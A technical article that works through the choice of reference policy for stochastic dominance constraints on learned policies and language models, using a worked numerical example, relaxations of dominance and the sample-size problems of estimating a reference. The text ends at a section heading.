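# Choosing the reference policy that a learned policy must dominate

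## Dominance requirements and the candidates for a reference policy

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that selects an action or response in each situation. Driving programs are policies, and so are language models that answer prompts. Developers often accept a learned policy, meaning one produced by training, if its average score is high enough or its average harm is low enough. A dominance requirement is a stricter test that compares the learned policy with a second policy, called the reference policy. The learned policy passes only if its whole distribution of outcomes, including bad episodes, is at least as good as the reference's. The developer must first choose the reference, because the same learned policy can pass against one reference and fail against another.

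An episode's return is its total score, where higher is better, and its cost is its total harm, where lower is better. Both vary between episodes because the policy's choices and the environment's responses may be random. In *Beyond Expectations*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the (discounted) sum of rewards under each policy as a random variable, and compare two policies by comparing these variables. A minus sign turns a cost into a return, so definitions for returns cover both.

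Comparing policies by their average cost can hide rare but severe harms. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, give the example of language models that write code or hold open-ended conversations, where a rare response may leak private data or contain severe abuse. A limit on average cost allows such responses if the ordinary ones are mild enough to offset them.

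### First-order and second-order dominance

Let X be the return of the learned policy and Y the return of the reference. X dominates Y in the first order if

P(X ≤ t) ≤ P(Y ≤ t) for every threshold t.

First-order dominance means that, for any threshold, the learned policy is at least as likely as the reference to score above it. An equivalent definition uses quantiles. Let Q(q) be the return that separates the worst fraction q of episodes from the rest. The learned policy dominates the reference if its Q(q) is at least as high as the reference's for every q between 0 and 1.

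*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the classical result that X dominates Y in the first order exactly when the expected value of u(X) is at least that of u(Y) for every non-decreasing function u. If u measures how much someone values a return, then everyone who prefers more to less would accept a learned policy that dominates the reference in its place, whatever their attitude to risk. Setting u(x) = x shows that the dominating policy also has at least as high an average return, but a higher average does not guarantee dominance.

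Second-order dominance is weaker. X dominates Y in the second order if

E[max(t − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(t − Y, 0)] for every t,

where E denotes the average. The expression max(t − X, 0) is the shortfall below a target t: zero if the return reaches the target, and otherwise the missing amount. Whatever target one sets, then, the learned policy misses it by no more on average than the reference does. The matching set of preferences is smaller too. It contains only the functions u that are non-decreasing and concave, meaning that each further unit of return is worth no more than the one before, which is how economists describe a dislike of risk.

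First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but not the reverse. Cen and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves that have the same center but different widths. The narrow curve dominates the wide one in the second order, but neither dominates in the first order because the wide one has a higher chance of both very low and very high returns. They also describe second-order dominance in a way familiar to risk managers, as a comparison of average returns over the worst 1 percent of episodes, the worst 2 percent, and so on through every fraction.

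Both relations are partial orders, meaning that they can leave two policies unranked. There may therefore be no policy that dominates all others, so a developer cannot simply train for one and needs a specific reference policy to compare against.

### The constrained problem and its origin in finance

The usual way to supply a comparison is to fix the reference and put dominance into the constraint of an optimization problem:

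maximize J(π) over the available policies π, subject to R(π) ⪰ R(π_ref).

J is the objective, R is the random return (or negative cost), π_ref is the reference policy, and ⪰ denotes first- or second-order dominance. The requirement is feasible if at least one available policy meets it. Among the policies that do, the optimizer picks the one with the highest J. J and R can measure different things. For example, Chittepu and colleagues maximize a helpfulness score and place the dominance constraint on harm.

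Dentcheva and Ruszczyński introduced the problem to operations research in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints* (2004), where they derived conditions for an optimal solution and applied the theory to a portfolio of assets. The investor maximizes expected return over portfolios whose random return dominates that of a benchmark. In a later chapter, *Portfolio Optimization with Risk Control by Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2010), they give an index or a reference portfolio as examples of the benchmark. An index is a natural choice in finance because an investor who dislikes the optimizer's portfolio can often buy the index instead. Dai, Xue and colleagues observe in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2022) that if the constraint requires second-order dominance, no risk-averse investor would prefer the benchmark to the solution.

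Market indexes still serve as benchmarks. Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa (2025) used an MSCI stock index in their experiments in *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization*. They call dominance a tight requirement in practice because it is often difficult to find anything that dominates a given benchmark. Their formulation also allows several benchmarks, all of which the solution must dominate. A developer could likewise require dominance over several reference policies, though each addition can only shrink the set of policies that pass.

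Haskell and Jain applied the constraint to sequential decisions in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012). A Markov decision process is the standard model of repeated choice, with states, actions and random transitions between states. They used dominance because a single function u is hard to choose without knowing a great deal about the decision-maker, whereas second-order dominance covers all risk-averse decision-makers. Unlike in the problem above, their reference is a fixed random variable that need not come from any policy, and their constraint applies to the distribution of reward over the long run of the process rather than to the return of an episode.

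Machine learning was slow to adopt dominance constraints, partly because they require so much computation. A dominance constraint contains one inequality for every threshold, and the standard reformulation adds variables whose number grows with the square of the number of possible outcomes. Dai and colleagues regard this as a major bottleneck and replace the reformulation with a method that works on random samples.

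### Four candidates for the reference

A learned policy has no market index. Four substitutes suggest themselves, and the reasons for choosing them differ.

**Human demonstrators** are the people whose recorded behavior the learner studies. Their behavior is an attractive reference when nobody can write down a good policy or a correct measure of cost, which is the situation Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues start from in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022). *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) offers a second reason, based on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people facing a hard task settle for acceptable behavior instead of seeking the best. On that view, the demonstrations contain information about what people will accept, even though nobody has stated the criteria.

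Ziebart and colleagues compare behavior on several cost features rather than by its distribution of return. They call behavior superhuman relative to a demonstration if it is no worse on any feature. Its cost is then no higher than the demonstration's under any non-negative weighting of the features, even if every demonstrator weighs them differently. Where no behavior can beat all the demonstrations, they minimize subdominance, the amount by which a policy falls short of beating a demonstration by a margin on every feature. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* stays closer to the definitions above and compares the expert's return distribution with the learner's. Because first-order dominance is hard to enforce directly during learning, its method penalizes violations.

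**The supervised fine-tuned model** is a language model trained on example answers, before reinforcement learning begins. In the standard procedure, developers next train a reward model on human judgments of which of two answers is better, then use reinforcement learning to raise the score that the reward model gives. A penalty during reinforcement learning keeps the learned policy from drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Chittepu and colleagues also use the fine-tuned model as the reference for dominance. This is convenient because the developer can draw as many responses from it as needed, on the same prompts, and score them with the same cost model as the learner's. But convenience is a weaker reason than acceptability, and anyone evaluating the fine-tuned model may not have judged its behavior good enough for release.

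**The previous deployed version** has a record of real use, and users already depend on its results. If any part of the distribution gets worse with the new version, some of those users may lose something they had, even if the average improves. Unlike a fixed reference, this one changes over time, because each accepted version becomes the reference for the next.

Cen and colleagues give a technical argument for updating the reference. With a fixed reference, the constrained problem cannot distinguish between two feasible solutions that have the same expected objective, even if one dominates the other. Their algorithm searches for a model that dominates the current one by a small margin across a chosen range of thresholds, makes it the new reference, and repeats. When no such model exists, the current one counts as approximately optimal. The algorithm replaces the reference at training steps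 rather than at public releases, so it offers a model for updating the reference at each release but doesn't test that practice. Dominance is transitive, so if every version in a chain dominates the one before, the last dominates the first.

**A hand-built controller** is a policy that engineers write as explicit rules, such as a program that brakes whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below a set distance. Engineers can inspect the rules and, in a simple enough setting, work out the outcomes in advance. They can also make the controller deliberately cautious, so that it gives up high returns to avoid low ones. However, for many tasks such a controller is hard to write, which is why developers turned to learning.

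### Checking dominance on a small example

The following invented example has one row for each candidate and one for a learned policy, A. Each policy has five equally likely returns, listed from lowest to highest.

| Policy | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Hand-built controller | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Demonstrators | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
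| Previous version | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Learned policy A | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

When returns are equally likely and the lists are the same length, we can check dominance without trying every threshold. For first-order dominance, we sort both lists and compare them position by position. The learned policy dominates if its return is at least as high in all five positions. For second-order dominance, we add up each sorted list from the lowest value and compare the running sums. The check for A against the fine-tuned model follows.

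| | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, return | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| A, return | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned model, running sum | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| A, running sum | 3 | 8 | 14 | 22 | 31 |

A is higher in every position, so it dominates the fine-tuned model in the first order. This implies second-order dominance, which the running sums confirm. The second running sum divided by two is the average of the two worst returns out of five, which is 4 for A and 1 for the fine-tuned model. Economists call the plot of these running sums a Lorenz curve, and Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected utility theory*, formulate second-order dominance as a comparison of two such curves. They find the problem numerically tractable when outcomes are equally probable, as they are here.

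When the lists differ in length, we can go back to using thresholds. Burtscheidt and Claus (2019), in *Bilevel Optimization under Uncertainty*, note that a benchmark with finitely many possible values needs only finitely many first-order comparisons. For the fine-tuned model, the thresholds 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are enough. For example, A reaches 6 or more in three cases out of five, and the fine-tuned model does so in two out of five. The result for A is not always the same against the other three references.

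A dominance requirement binds if removing it would change the policy that the optimizer chooses. It is slack where the policy exceeds it, as policy A exceeds the fine-tuned model in every position. Where the requirement is slack, its multiplier, the weight the optimizer puts on it, is zero. A margin is the amount by which the learned policy must beat the reference. Policy A would pass with a margin of 1 in every position but not with a margin of 2, because its best return is only 1 higher. A tolerance is the amount by which the learned policy may fall short of the reference and still pass.

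Ziebart and colleagues use a margin so that behavior that beats the recorded demonstrations is more likely to beat demonstrations by people outside the sample. In their experiments, Chittepu and colleagues instead apply a margin to the average gap between the two policies. They take the gap at each quantile, count it only where the learned policy is better, and average over all quantiles. This average must be at least 10 units on their cost model, which gave the fine-tuned model an average cost of about 0. If we compare A with the fine-tuned model, using returns instead of costs, the gaps are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, which average 2.2.

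An average of this kind can be large even when one policy does not dominate the other. If A's lowest return changes from 3 to −1, A no longer dominates the fine-tuned model in either order, since its worst case is now below 0. The average of the favorable gaps is still 1.6, because it leaves out the one position where A is worse. Chittepu and colleagues state that the guaranteed improvement is the full margin only if unfavorable gaps such as this one vanish. They expect those gaps to approach zero as training converges, but the constraint does not enforce this.

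## What dominance over a given reference proves, and when no policy can achieve it

### A floor at the reference's own level

Dominance can be written as a list of inequalities between expected values, one for each function u that the order covers. Each inequality guarantees a bound on the learned policy's expected value of u, and that bound is always the reference policy's expected value of u.

The fine-tuned model from the example has returns 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. With u(x) = x, dominating this model guarantees an average return of at least 4. If u is 1 for returns of 4 or more and 0 otherwise, dominance guarantees at least a 60 percent chance of a return of 4 or more. Second-order dominance does not guarantee this, because this u is not concave. With u(x) = −max(5 − x, 0), dominance guarantees an average shortfall below 5 of at most 1.8.

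These guarantees show only that the new policy is no worse than the reference, so they guarantee little if the reference is bad. A policy with returns 0, 2, 4, 6 and 9 dominates the fine-tuned model in the first order but still returns 0 in one episode out of five. If a return of 0 means that the model leaked private data, the new policy leaks as often as the fine-tuned model.

Dentcheva and Yi (2025), in *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport*, assume that the decision-maker can name a benchmark with an acceptable distribution. No theorem about dominance can prove that the benchmark is acceptable. They add that some applications have no natural benchmark, and that finding one is especially difficult for multistage decisions. Comparing only the total return of an episode avoids the need for a benchmark at every stage, but someone still has to judge whether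 the reference's totals are good enough.

The floor also applies to the whole distribution, not to each situation. Suppose half of a model's users ask about medicine and half about law, and the reference scores 8 on every medical question and 0 on every legal one. A learned policy that scores 0 on medicine and 9 on law first-order dominates the reference, although every medical user is worse off. To protect each group, a developer has to impose a separate dominance requirement for each.

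### Nested and incomparable references

Dominance is transitive, so if one reference dominates another, any policy that dominates the better one also dominates the worse one. In the example, the previous version (3, 4, 6, 7, 8) and the demonstrators (1, 4, 6, 8, 10) both dominate the fine-tuned model in the first order. A developer who requires first-order dominance over either of them gains nothing by also requiring it over the fine-tuned model.

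The hand-built controller, which always returns 5, dominates the fine-tuned model in the second order but not the first. A policy that passes against the controller in the second order therefore also passes against the fine-tuned model in that order. This inference fails in the first order. For example, the controller passes against itself because the distributions are identical, but it fails against the fine-tuned model because it never reaches that model's returns of 6 or 8.

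Neither order ranks the other three references against each other. The previous version has a better worst return than the demonstrators but a lower average (5.6 against 5.8). The controller has the best worst return of the three and the lowest average. When neither of two references dominates the other, dominating one is a different test from dominating the other, because each reference passes the test against itself and fails the other. None of these three is therefore the strictest choice.

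### Policy A against each reference

Policy A has returns 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the earlier check showed that it dominates the fine-tuned model. The next table gives A's return minus the reference's at each position, and the same difference for the running sums. A dominates the reference in the first order if none of the return differences is negative, and in the second order if none of the running-sum differences is negative.

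| Reference | Differences in return | Differences in running sum | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3, 6, 8, 10, 11 | passes | passes |
| Previous version | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | passes | passes |
| Demonstrators | 2, 1, 0, 0, −1 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 | fails | passes |
| Hand-built controller | −2, 0, 1, 3, 4 | −2, −2, −1, 2, 6 | fails | fails |

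A fails to dominate the demonstrators in the first order only because its best return is 9 and theirs is 10. It does dominate them in the second order, because its better results in bad episodes make up for the lower maximum.

A does not dominate the controller in either order, even though its average return is 6.2 and the controller's is 5. The controller's average shortfall at the target t = 5 is zero. A policy that dominates it in the second order must also have zero average shortfall there, so it can never return less than 5. Even one return of 4.9 in a million episodes would rule out dominance.

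This argument works for any reference if we set t to its worst return. In both orders, a policy that dominates a reference never gets a return below the reference's worst. A predictable reference is therefore hard to dominate even if its average return is modest. Dominating a reference that occasionally has terrible episodes does not rule out terrible episodes in the learned policy.

### When no policy can pass

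If the learner could adopt the reference policy itself, the requirement is always feasible, because every distribution dominates itself, though training may not find a matching policy. The learner can normally adopt the fine-tuned model's policy, since reinforcement learning starts from it. The same is true of the previous version's policy, unless the developer has since moved to a smaller model or banned some of the old behavior.

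Requiring the learned policy to beat the reference by a margin removes the guarantee that some policy can qualify. For example, if the reference is already the best available policy, no policy can beat it by a margin of 1 at every position, and the developer would have to reject even the reference itself.

Human demonstrators and hand-built controllers may follow policies that are unavailable to the learner. A human driver may notice things that the car's sensors miss, and a controller may read an instrument that the learner cannot. *Minimizing Benchmark-Relative Drawdown Duration via Occupation Time Penalization* (2026) describes the same problem in finance, where an investor cannot replicate a benchmark that depends on risks no traded asset carries. Even when suitable assets exist, limits on the portfolio can prevent the investor from replicating the benchmark.

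A learner that cannot copy a reference may still be able to dominate it, so the developer needs to check feasibility directly. Three comparisons can rule it out quickly:

- In either order, some available policy must have an average return at least as high as the reference's.
- In either order, some available policy must have a worst return at least as high as the reference's.
- In the first order, some available policy must also have a best return at least as high as the reference's.

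Passing all three is not enough, because a different policy may pass each one.

Suppose a speed limit that the demonstrators ignored caps the learner's return at 9. The demonstrators score above 9 in one episode out of five, so no policy that obeys the limit can first-order dominate them. Requiring first-order dominance would therefore rule out every candidate, however safe, because none can match results that depended on speeding. Second-order dominance is still possible if A is available, since A never exceeds 9. A cap alone makes second-order dominance impossible only if it is below the reference's average, here 5.8. A policy that returned 6 every time would second-order dominate these demonstrators, because anyone who dislikes risk prefers a certain 6 to a gamble that averages 5.8.

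Developers may also choose an unattainable reference on purpose. Dentcheva and Yi mention radiation therapy design, where planners may pick an ideal benchmark that no treatment can reach and look for a treatment that comes close. A set of human demonstrations can create a similar situation if each demonstrator excels at something different.

### Requiring dominance over several references

A developer who cannot decide between references might require dominance over all of them. This is equivalent to dominance over a single distribution, the lowest one that dominates every reference. Nendel (2019), in *A note on stochastic dominance and compactness*, shows that this least upper bound exists in both orders for any suitably bounded set of distributions, including any finite set of references with bounded returns. *Benchmark Beating with the Increasing Convex Order* (2023) likewise reduces many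 benchmarks to one, for a related order that suits people who like risk.

For first-order dominance, we build the combined distribution by taking the highest quantile at each level. Mao, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization*, apply this formula to financial losses to merge several risk estimates into one cautious model. For second-order dominance, *Maxitive functions with respect to general orders* (2024) gives a formula that takes the highest lower-tail average at each level. When returns are equally likely, this means taking the highest running sum.

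| All four references together | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest return at each position | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Highest running sum | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 29 | |
| Returns with those running sums | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 |

The first row is the first-order bar. The controller sets its two lowest values and the demonstrators its two highest, so to meet it a policy must be as cautious as the controller in its bad episodes and as successful as the demonstrators in its good ones. The bar's average of 6.8 is higher than the average of every reference and of A. A learner can always match any single reference available to it, but there may be no policy that dominates all four, even if all four are available.

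Second-order dominance requires much less. A policy with returns 5, 5, 5, 5 and 9 passes, although its average of 5.8 only equals the demonstrators' average. (The exact minimum is slightly lower, because running sums can cross between two positions. It is a return of 5 with probability 80 percent, 8 with 10 percent and 10 with 10 percent.) A has a higher average than this policy but still fails, because it sometimes returns 3.

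Requiring a policy to dominate a pool of the references is weaker than requiring it to dominate each one. Mao and colleagues prove that adding mixtures of the original distributions leaves their combined distribution unchanged. Similarly, adding mixtures to the set of references changes nothing here, because a policy that dominates every reference also dominates any mixture of them. But a policy can dominate a mixture without dominating every reference. If we mix episodes from the controller and the demonstrators in equal parts, the ten equally likely returns are 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 10. A dominates this pool in the second order although it fails against the controller, because the demonstrators' poor episodes lower the pool's floor. In the same way, if a developer pools recordings from careful and careless demonstrators, the policy no longer has to match the careful ones' floor.

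### What each relaxation gives up

If no available policy dominates the reference, the developer can choose another reference or relax the dominance relation. Each relaxation loses some of the guarantees of strict dominance.

**Moving to a higher order** is the simplest change. Going from the first order to the second lets A pass against the demonstrators, but the guarantee then covers only people who dislike risk. Xu (2026), in *Portfolio Analysis Based on Markowitz Stochastic Dominance Criteria*, reviews evidence that many investors seek risk over gains and avoid it over losses, with both measured from some starting level. Someone who cares only about how far a return exceeds 8 would choose the demonstrators, whose average excess is 0.4, over A, whose average excess is 0.2. This loss of coverage may be acceptable in a safety test, since few people would want a system to take more risks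 to improve its best episodes.

Orders above the second raise the shortfall max(t − X, 0) to a power before averaging it, so deep shortfalls count for more. Lakshmanan and colleagues note that the requirement becomes less restrictive as the order rises, and that the limiting order compares only the worst returns. In their experiment with portfolios of five sectors, raising the order from two to infinity increased the highest average return that met the constraint from about 0.30 to about 0.35 percent. In another, with five technology shares, the optimizer moved most of the money into Nvidia and Apple. But A still fails to dominate the controller at any higher order, because even the limiting order requires A's worst return to be at least 5.

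**Restricting the comparison to the lower tail** drops the thresholds that matter least for safety. Burtscheidt and Claus describe both full dominance over a benchmark and a requirement that sets probability limits at a few chosen thresholds. If the developer compares A with the demonstrators only at thresholds below 9, A passes the first-order test. However, the restricted test no longer guarantees an average at least as high as the demonstrators'. With only thresholds below 8, a policy with returns 1, 4, 6, 8 and 8 would pass, even though it averages 5.4 and the demonstrators average 5.8.

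Chittepu and colleagues offer a more gradual version, in which the developer gives more weight to gaps at the highest-cost quantiles. They link each choice of weights to a spectral risk measure, a weighted average of costs that can emphasize the worst ones. A medical system could put nearly all the weight on severe harm, and a general assistant could spread it more evenly. However, someone has to choose the weights, which plain dominance doesn't require.

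**A tolerance** can apply to returns or to probabilities, and the two protect against different things. With a tolerance of 1 in return, A passes against the demonstrators in the first order, and with a tolerance of 2 it passes against the controller. This is the same as lowering every return of the reference by that amount, so the floor drops but still exists. A tolerance in probability instead requires

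P(X ≤ t) ≤ P(Y ≤ t) + δ for every t.

With δ = 0.2, A passes against the controller, but so would a policy that returned −1,000 in one episode in five. This tolerance limits how often the learned policy falls below the floor, but not how far. A tolerance measured in return is therefore much safer for rare and severe harms.

**A penalty on the distance from dominance** avoids fixing a tolerance in advance. Dentcheva and Yi measure how far X is from the nearest distribution that dominates the reference Y in the second order. Their distance between two distributions is the average gap between their quantiles. Let L(p) be the integral of the quantile function from 0 to p. For equally likely returns, this is the running sum divided by the number of returns. They prove that the distance is

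max(0, max over p of [L_Y(p) − L_X(p)]).

For A and the controller, the largest gap between running sums is 2, and dividing it by the five returns gives a distance of 0.4. The nearest distribution that passes is 5, 5, 6, 8 and 9, which raises A's worst return from 3 to 5 and leaves the others unchanged. Dentcheva and Yi show that a nearest distribution can always be found by raising returns without lowering any, so the distance is the average improvement the policy still needs.

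Their method subtracts this distance, times a weight, from the objective (they minimize, so they add it). If the original requirement is feasible and the weight is large enough, the solution is the same as under the strict constraint. Otherwise, the solution allows some distance in exchange for a better objective. If the distance is 0.4, the policy's average shortfall below any target is at most 0.4 more than the reference's. But a policy can meet this bound and still have a small chance of a very low return, and with a fixed weight, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh an increase in harm.

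**Almost dominance** allows violations that are small compared with the total difference between two distributions. *Almost Dominance* (2023) restates the definition that Leshno and Levy introduced in 2002. For each policy, a curve shows the probability of scoring t or less. The violation ratio is the share of the area between the two curves where the learned policy is worse. A ratio of zero means strict first-order dominance, and the developer accepts a policy if its ratio is at most ε, for some ε less than one half.

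With equally likely returns, we can compute the ratio from the differences in return. Against the demonstrators, A's differences are 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1. The unfavorable part is 1 out of a total absolute difference of 4, so the ratio is 0.25. Against the controller, the differences are −2, 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the ratio is 2 out of 10, or 0.20. Because the ratio lets A's high returns compensate for its low ones, A appears closer to dominating the controller than to dominating the demonstrators, even though it dominates the demonstrators in the second order and doesn't dominate the controller in any order.

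Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024) explain in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* that almost dominance leaves out "extreme or pathological" functions u and keeps the preferences of most decision-makers. In the example, A gains 8 units over the controller in its better episodes and loses 2 in its worst, so anyone who values a unit of return at most four times as much in one part of the range as in another will accept A in place of the controller. Someone who values each unit below 5 five times as much as each unit above it will refuse, and this is the kind of preference that almost dominance leaves out. It may be extreme for an investor, but it is quite ordinary for someone trying to prevent serious harm.

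As ε approaches one half, almost first-order dominance turns into a comparison of averages, which is what dominance was meant to replace. Almost dominance is appealing partly for statistical reasons. Baíllo and colleagues point out that samples can support a finding of almost dominance but cannot establish strict dominance. For similar reasons, *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) compares language models using first- and second-order almost dominance.

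*Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization* (2015) narrows the family of functions in another way, keeping only those within a set distance of one chosen function that approximates the decision-maker's preferences. In the paper's hypothetical example, a buyer picks the lottery tickets she would be willing to buy from a list, and her choices set the distance. A developer could question users or safety staff in a similar way, but would first have to write down an approximate function, and the difficulty of doing so is a main reason for using dominance.

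The results for A under these relaxations are as follows.

| Relaxation | A against the demonstrators | A against the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Second or any higher order | passes | fails |
| First order, thresholds below 9 only | passes | fails |
| Tolerance in return needed, first order | 1 | 2 |
| Distance from second-order dominance | 0 | 0.4 |
| Violation ratio, first order | 0.25 | 0.20 |

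A can pass against the controller only under a relaxation that permits returns below 5. If the developer chose the controller because its return never falls below 5, such a relaxation removes the reason for choosing it. A tolerance in return at least makes the new floor explicit, since a tolerance of 2 lowers it to 3.

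## References estimated from few or selected episodes

The examples so far treat the reference's distribution as known. In practice a developer has a sample of recorded episodes, and the sample can be better than the policy that produced it. For example, the demonstrators return 1, 4, 6, 8 or 10 with equal probability. If a developer records five demonstrations, there is a 33 percent chance that none of them returns 1. The worst recorded return is then at least 4, so policy A, which sometimes returns 3, does not dominate the recorded returns in either order, even though it dominates the demonstrators' true distribution in the second order. A lucky reference is one whose recorded results are better than its true distribution.

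There is also a 26 percent chance that at least two of the five demonstrations return 1, making the demonstrators look more careless than they are.

### How often an equally good policy fails

Suppose the learned policy and the reference have exactly the same continuous distribution of returns. A developer records the returns from n episodes of each, sorts both lists and compares them rank by rank. The learned policy passes if its return is higher at every rank.

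To find the chance of a pass, merge the 2n returns into one sorted list and mark each one L (learned) or R (reference). Because the two distributions are identical, every arrangement of the marks is equally likely, and there are C(2n, n) arrangements, the number of ways to choose n positions out of 2n. The learned policy is higher at every rank exactly when the first R comes before the first L, the second R before the second L, and so on. With n = 2, the arrangements RRLL and RLRL pass and the other four fail, so the chance is 1/3. In general the number that pass is C(2n, n)/(n + 1), known as the Catalan number, and the chance of a pass is

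1/(n + 1).

For n = 20, an equally good policy passes a literal first-order test 4.8 percent of the time. It passes more often if many returns are tied, since a tie counts as a pass. A literal second-order test is easier, but an equally good policy still passes it at most half the time, because its worst recorded return is as likely to be below the reference's as above it.

*Finite sampling inequalities* (Greene and Wellner, 2015) uses a more general formula. With probability C(2n, n − a)/C(2n, n), there is at least one threshold where an equal policy's share of episodes at or below it exceeds the reference's share by a/n or more. Setting a = 1 gives n/(n + 1), the chance of failing the literal test. The last column below gives the tolerance in probability that lets an equal policy pass at least 95 percent of the time.

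| Episodes of each policy | Chance of passing at every rank | Tolerance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.17 |
| 600 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

With more episodes, a perfect pass is less likely because the policy can lose at more ranks, but the losses get smaller. A tolerance of 0.35 is far too large for a safety test.

Exceeding another sample at most ranks is weaker evidence of dominance than it looks. del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018), in *Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order*, recall a theorem of Chung and Feller: if two samples of size n come from the same distribution, the number of ranks at which the first exceeds the second is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n. With 20 ranks, winning all 20 is as likely as winning ten. In 1876 Charles Darwin asked Francis Galton about two samples of 15 measurements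 each. Galton sorted each sample and found the order reversed at only two ranks. If the distributions were equal, two or fewer reversals would occur with probability 3/16, or about 19 percent, more often than Galton suspected.

### Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint

When a reference is chosen for its high score, that score is more likely to be too high. Suppose a developer saves ten equally good checkpoints (copies of a model at different stages of training), estimates each one's average return with a standard error of one point, and makes the highest scorer the reference. Its recorded score then overstates its true average by about 1.54 points, the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. An eleventh checkpoint that is just as good and is scored in the same way has only a 1 in 11 chance of beating the recorded score.

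Usually the checkpoints do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the overstatement for this case. For independent errors it is

κ e² / √(s² + e²),

where e is the standard error, s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true averages, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. With ten checkpoints and s = e = 1, the overstatement is about 1.09 points. The number of candidates matters less than the noise: κ rises only from 1.03 for four candidates to 1.77 for sixteen. The formula concerns averages, but a winning score usually rests on episodes with fewer bad results than normal, so the recorded distribution is too good as well.

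Hu and Tang also measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small, reused set of questions. Hu and Tang compared accuracy rates, not full distributions. With 16 questions in the set, the final instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

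When an incumbent's score is too high by luck, every later candidate has to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang's results are consistent with this. With 16 questions, the measured gains of rewrites that replaced an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, less than the 9.7 points their model predicted for fresh questions. They could not establish whether inflated scores had caused real improvements to be rejected. Few late rewrites were better than the incumbent by more than the measurement error, so there may have been few improvements to reject. Such errors can also accumulate when each accepted version becomes the next reference.

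### The number of episodes needed

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error at every threshold at once. Let F(t) be the true probability of a return of t or less, and let F̂(t) be the share of n independent episodes with such a return. For any ε > 0,

P(F(t) − F̂(t) > ε for some t) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The same bound holds for errors in the other direction. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) proves that the one-sided form holds for every ε, which removed a restriction in earlier work. Keeping the error on one side to at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence requires about 600 episodes, the solution for n of exp(−2n × 0.05²) = 0.05. An error of 0.01 requires about 15,000 episodes, because n is inversely proportional to the square of the error.

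The inequality is already close to exact, so a tighter one would help little. For 100 episodes, it gives a probability of at most 5.6 percent that the one-sided error exceeds 0.12, and *Crossing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Boundary* (2025) gives the exact probability as 5.2 percent. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues observe in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) that evaluations of robot policies commonly use fewer than 50 runs. At 50 runs, the inequality allows an error of 0.17.

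Even 600 episodes provide little information about rare disasters. As *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the true distribution can place up to ε more probability below any threshold than the sample does. If none of the 600 episodes is a disaster, the inequality still allows a disaster rate of 5 percent. Calculating the bound directly for disasters lowers it to about 0.5 percent, because a policy with that rate would complete 600 episodes without a disaster only about 5 percent of the time. Reeve's bounds for separate parts of the distribution are also tighter in the tails. But to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 episodes without a disaster.

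### References sampled on hard cases

A reference can also look too weak because the developer tested it on cases it was known to handle badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two test sets of this kind. One consists of difficult conversations from real use, built around cases where OpenAI's existing models did not yet respond well. The other contains jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, written by programs instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI expected the older models to refuse less often on the second set and warns that their scores do not represent real traffic. Both sets measure rates of safe responses or refusals, not whole distributions of harm.

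Suppose a reference model and a new model each fail on 10 percent of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If the test set contains only prompts on which the reference failed, the reference scores zero and the new model scores 90 percent, although they are equally good on ordinary prompts. Hard cases are still useful for checking whether a new model has fixed known failures, but a dominance test needs prompts chosen without regard to either model's results.

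### Fresh runs and paired runs

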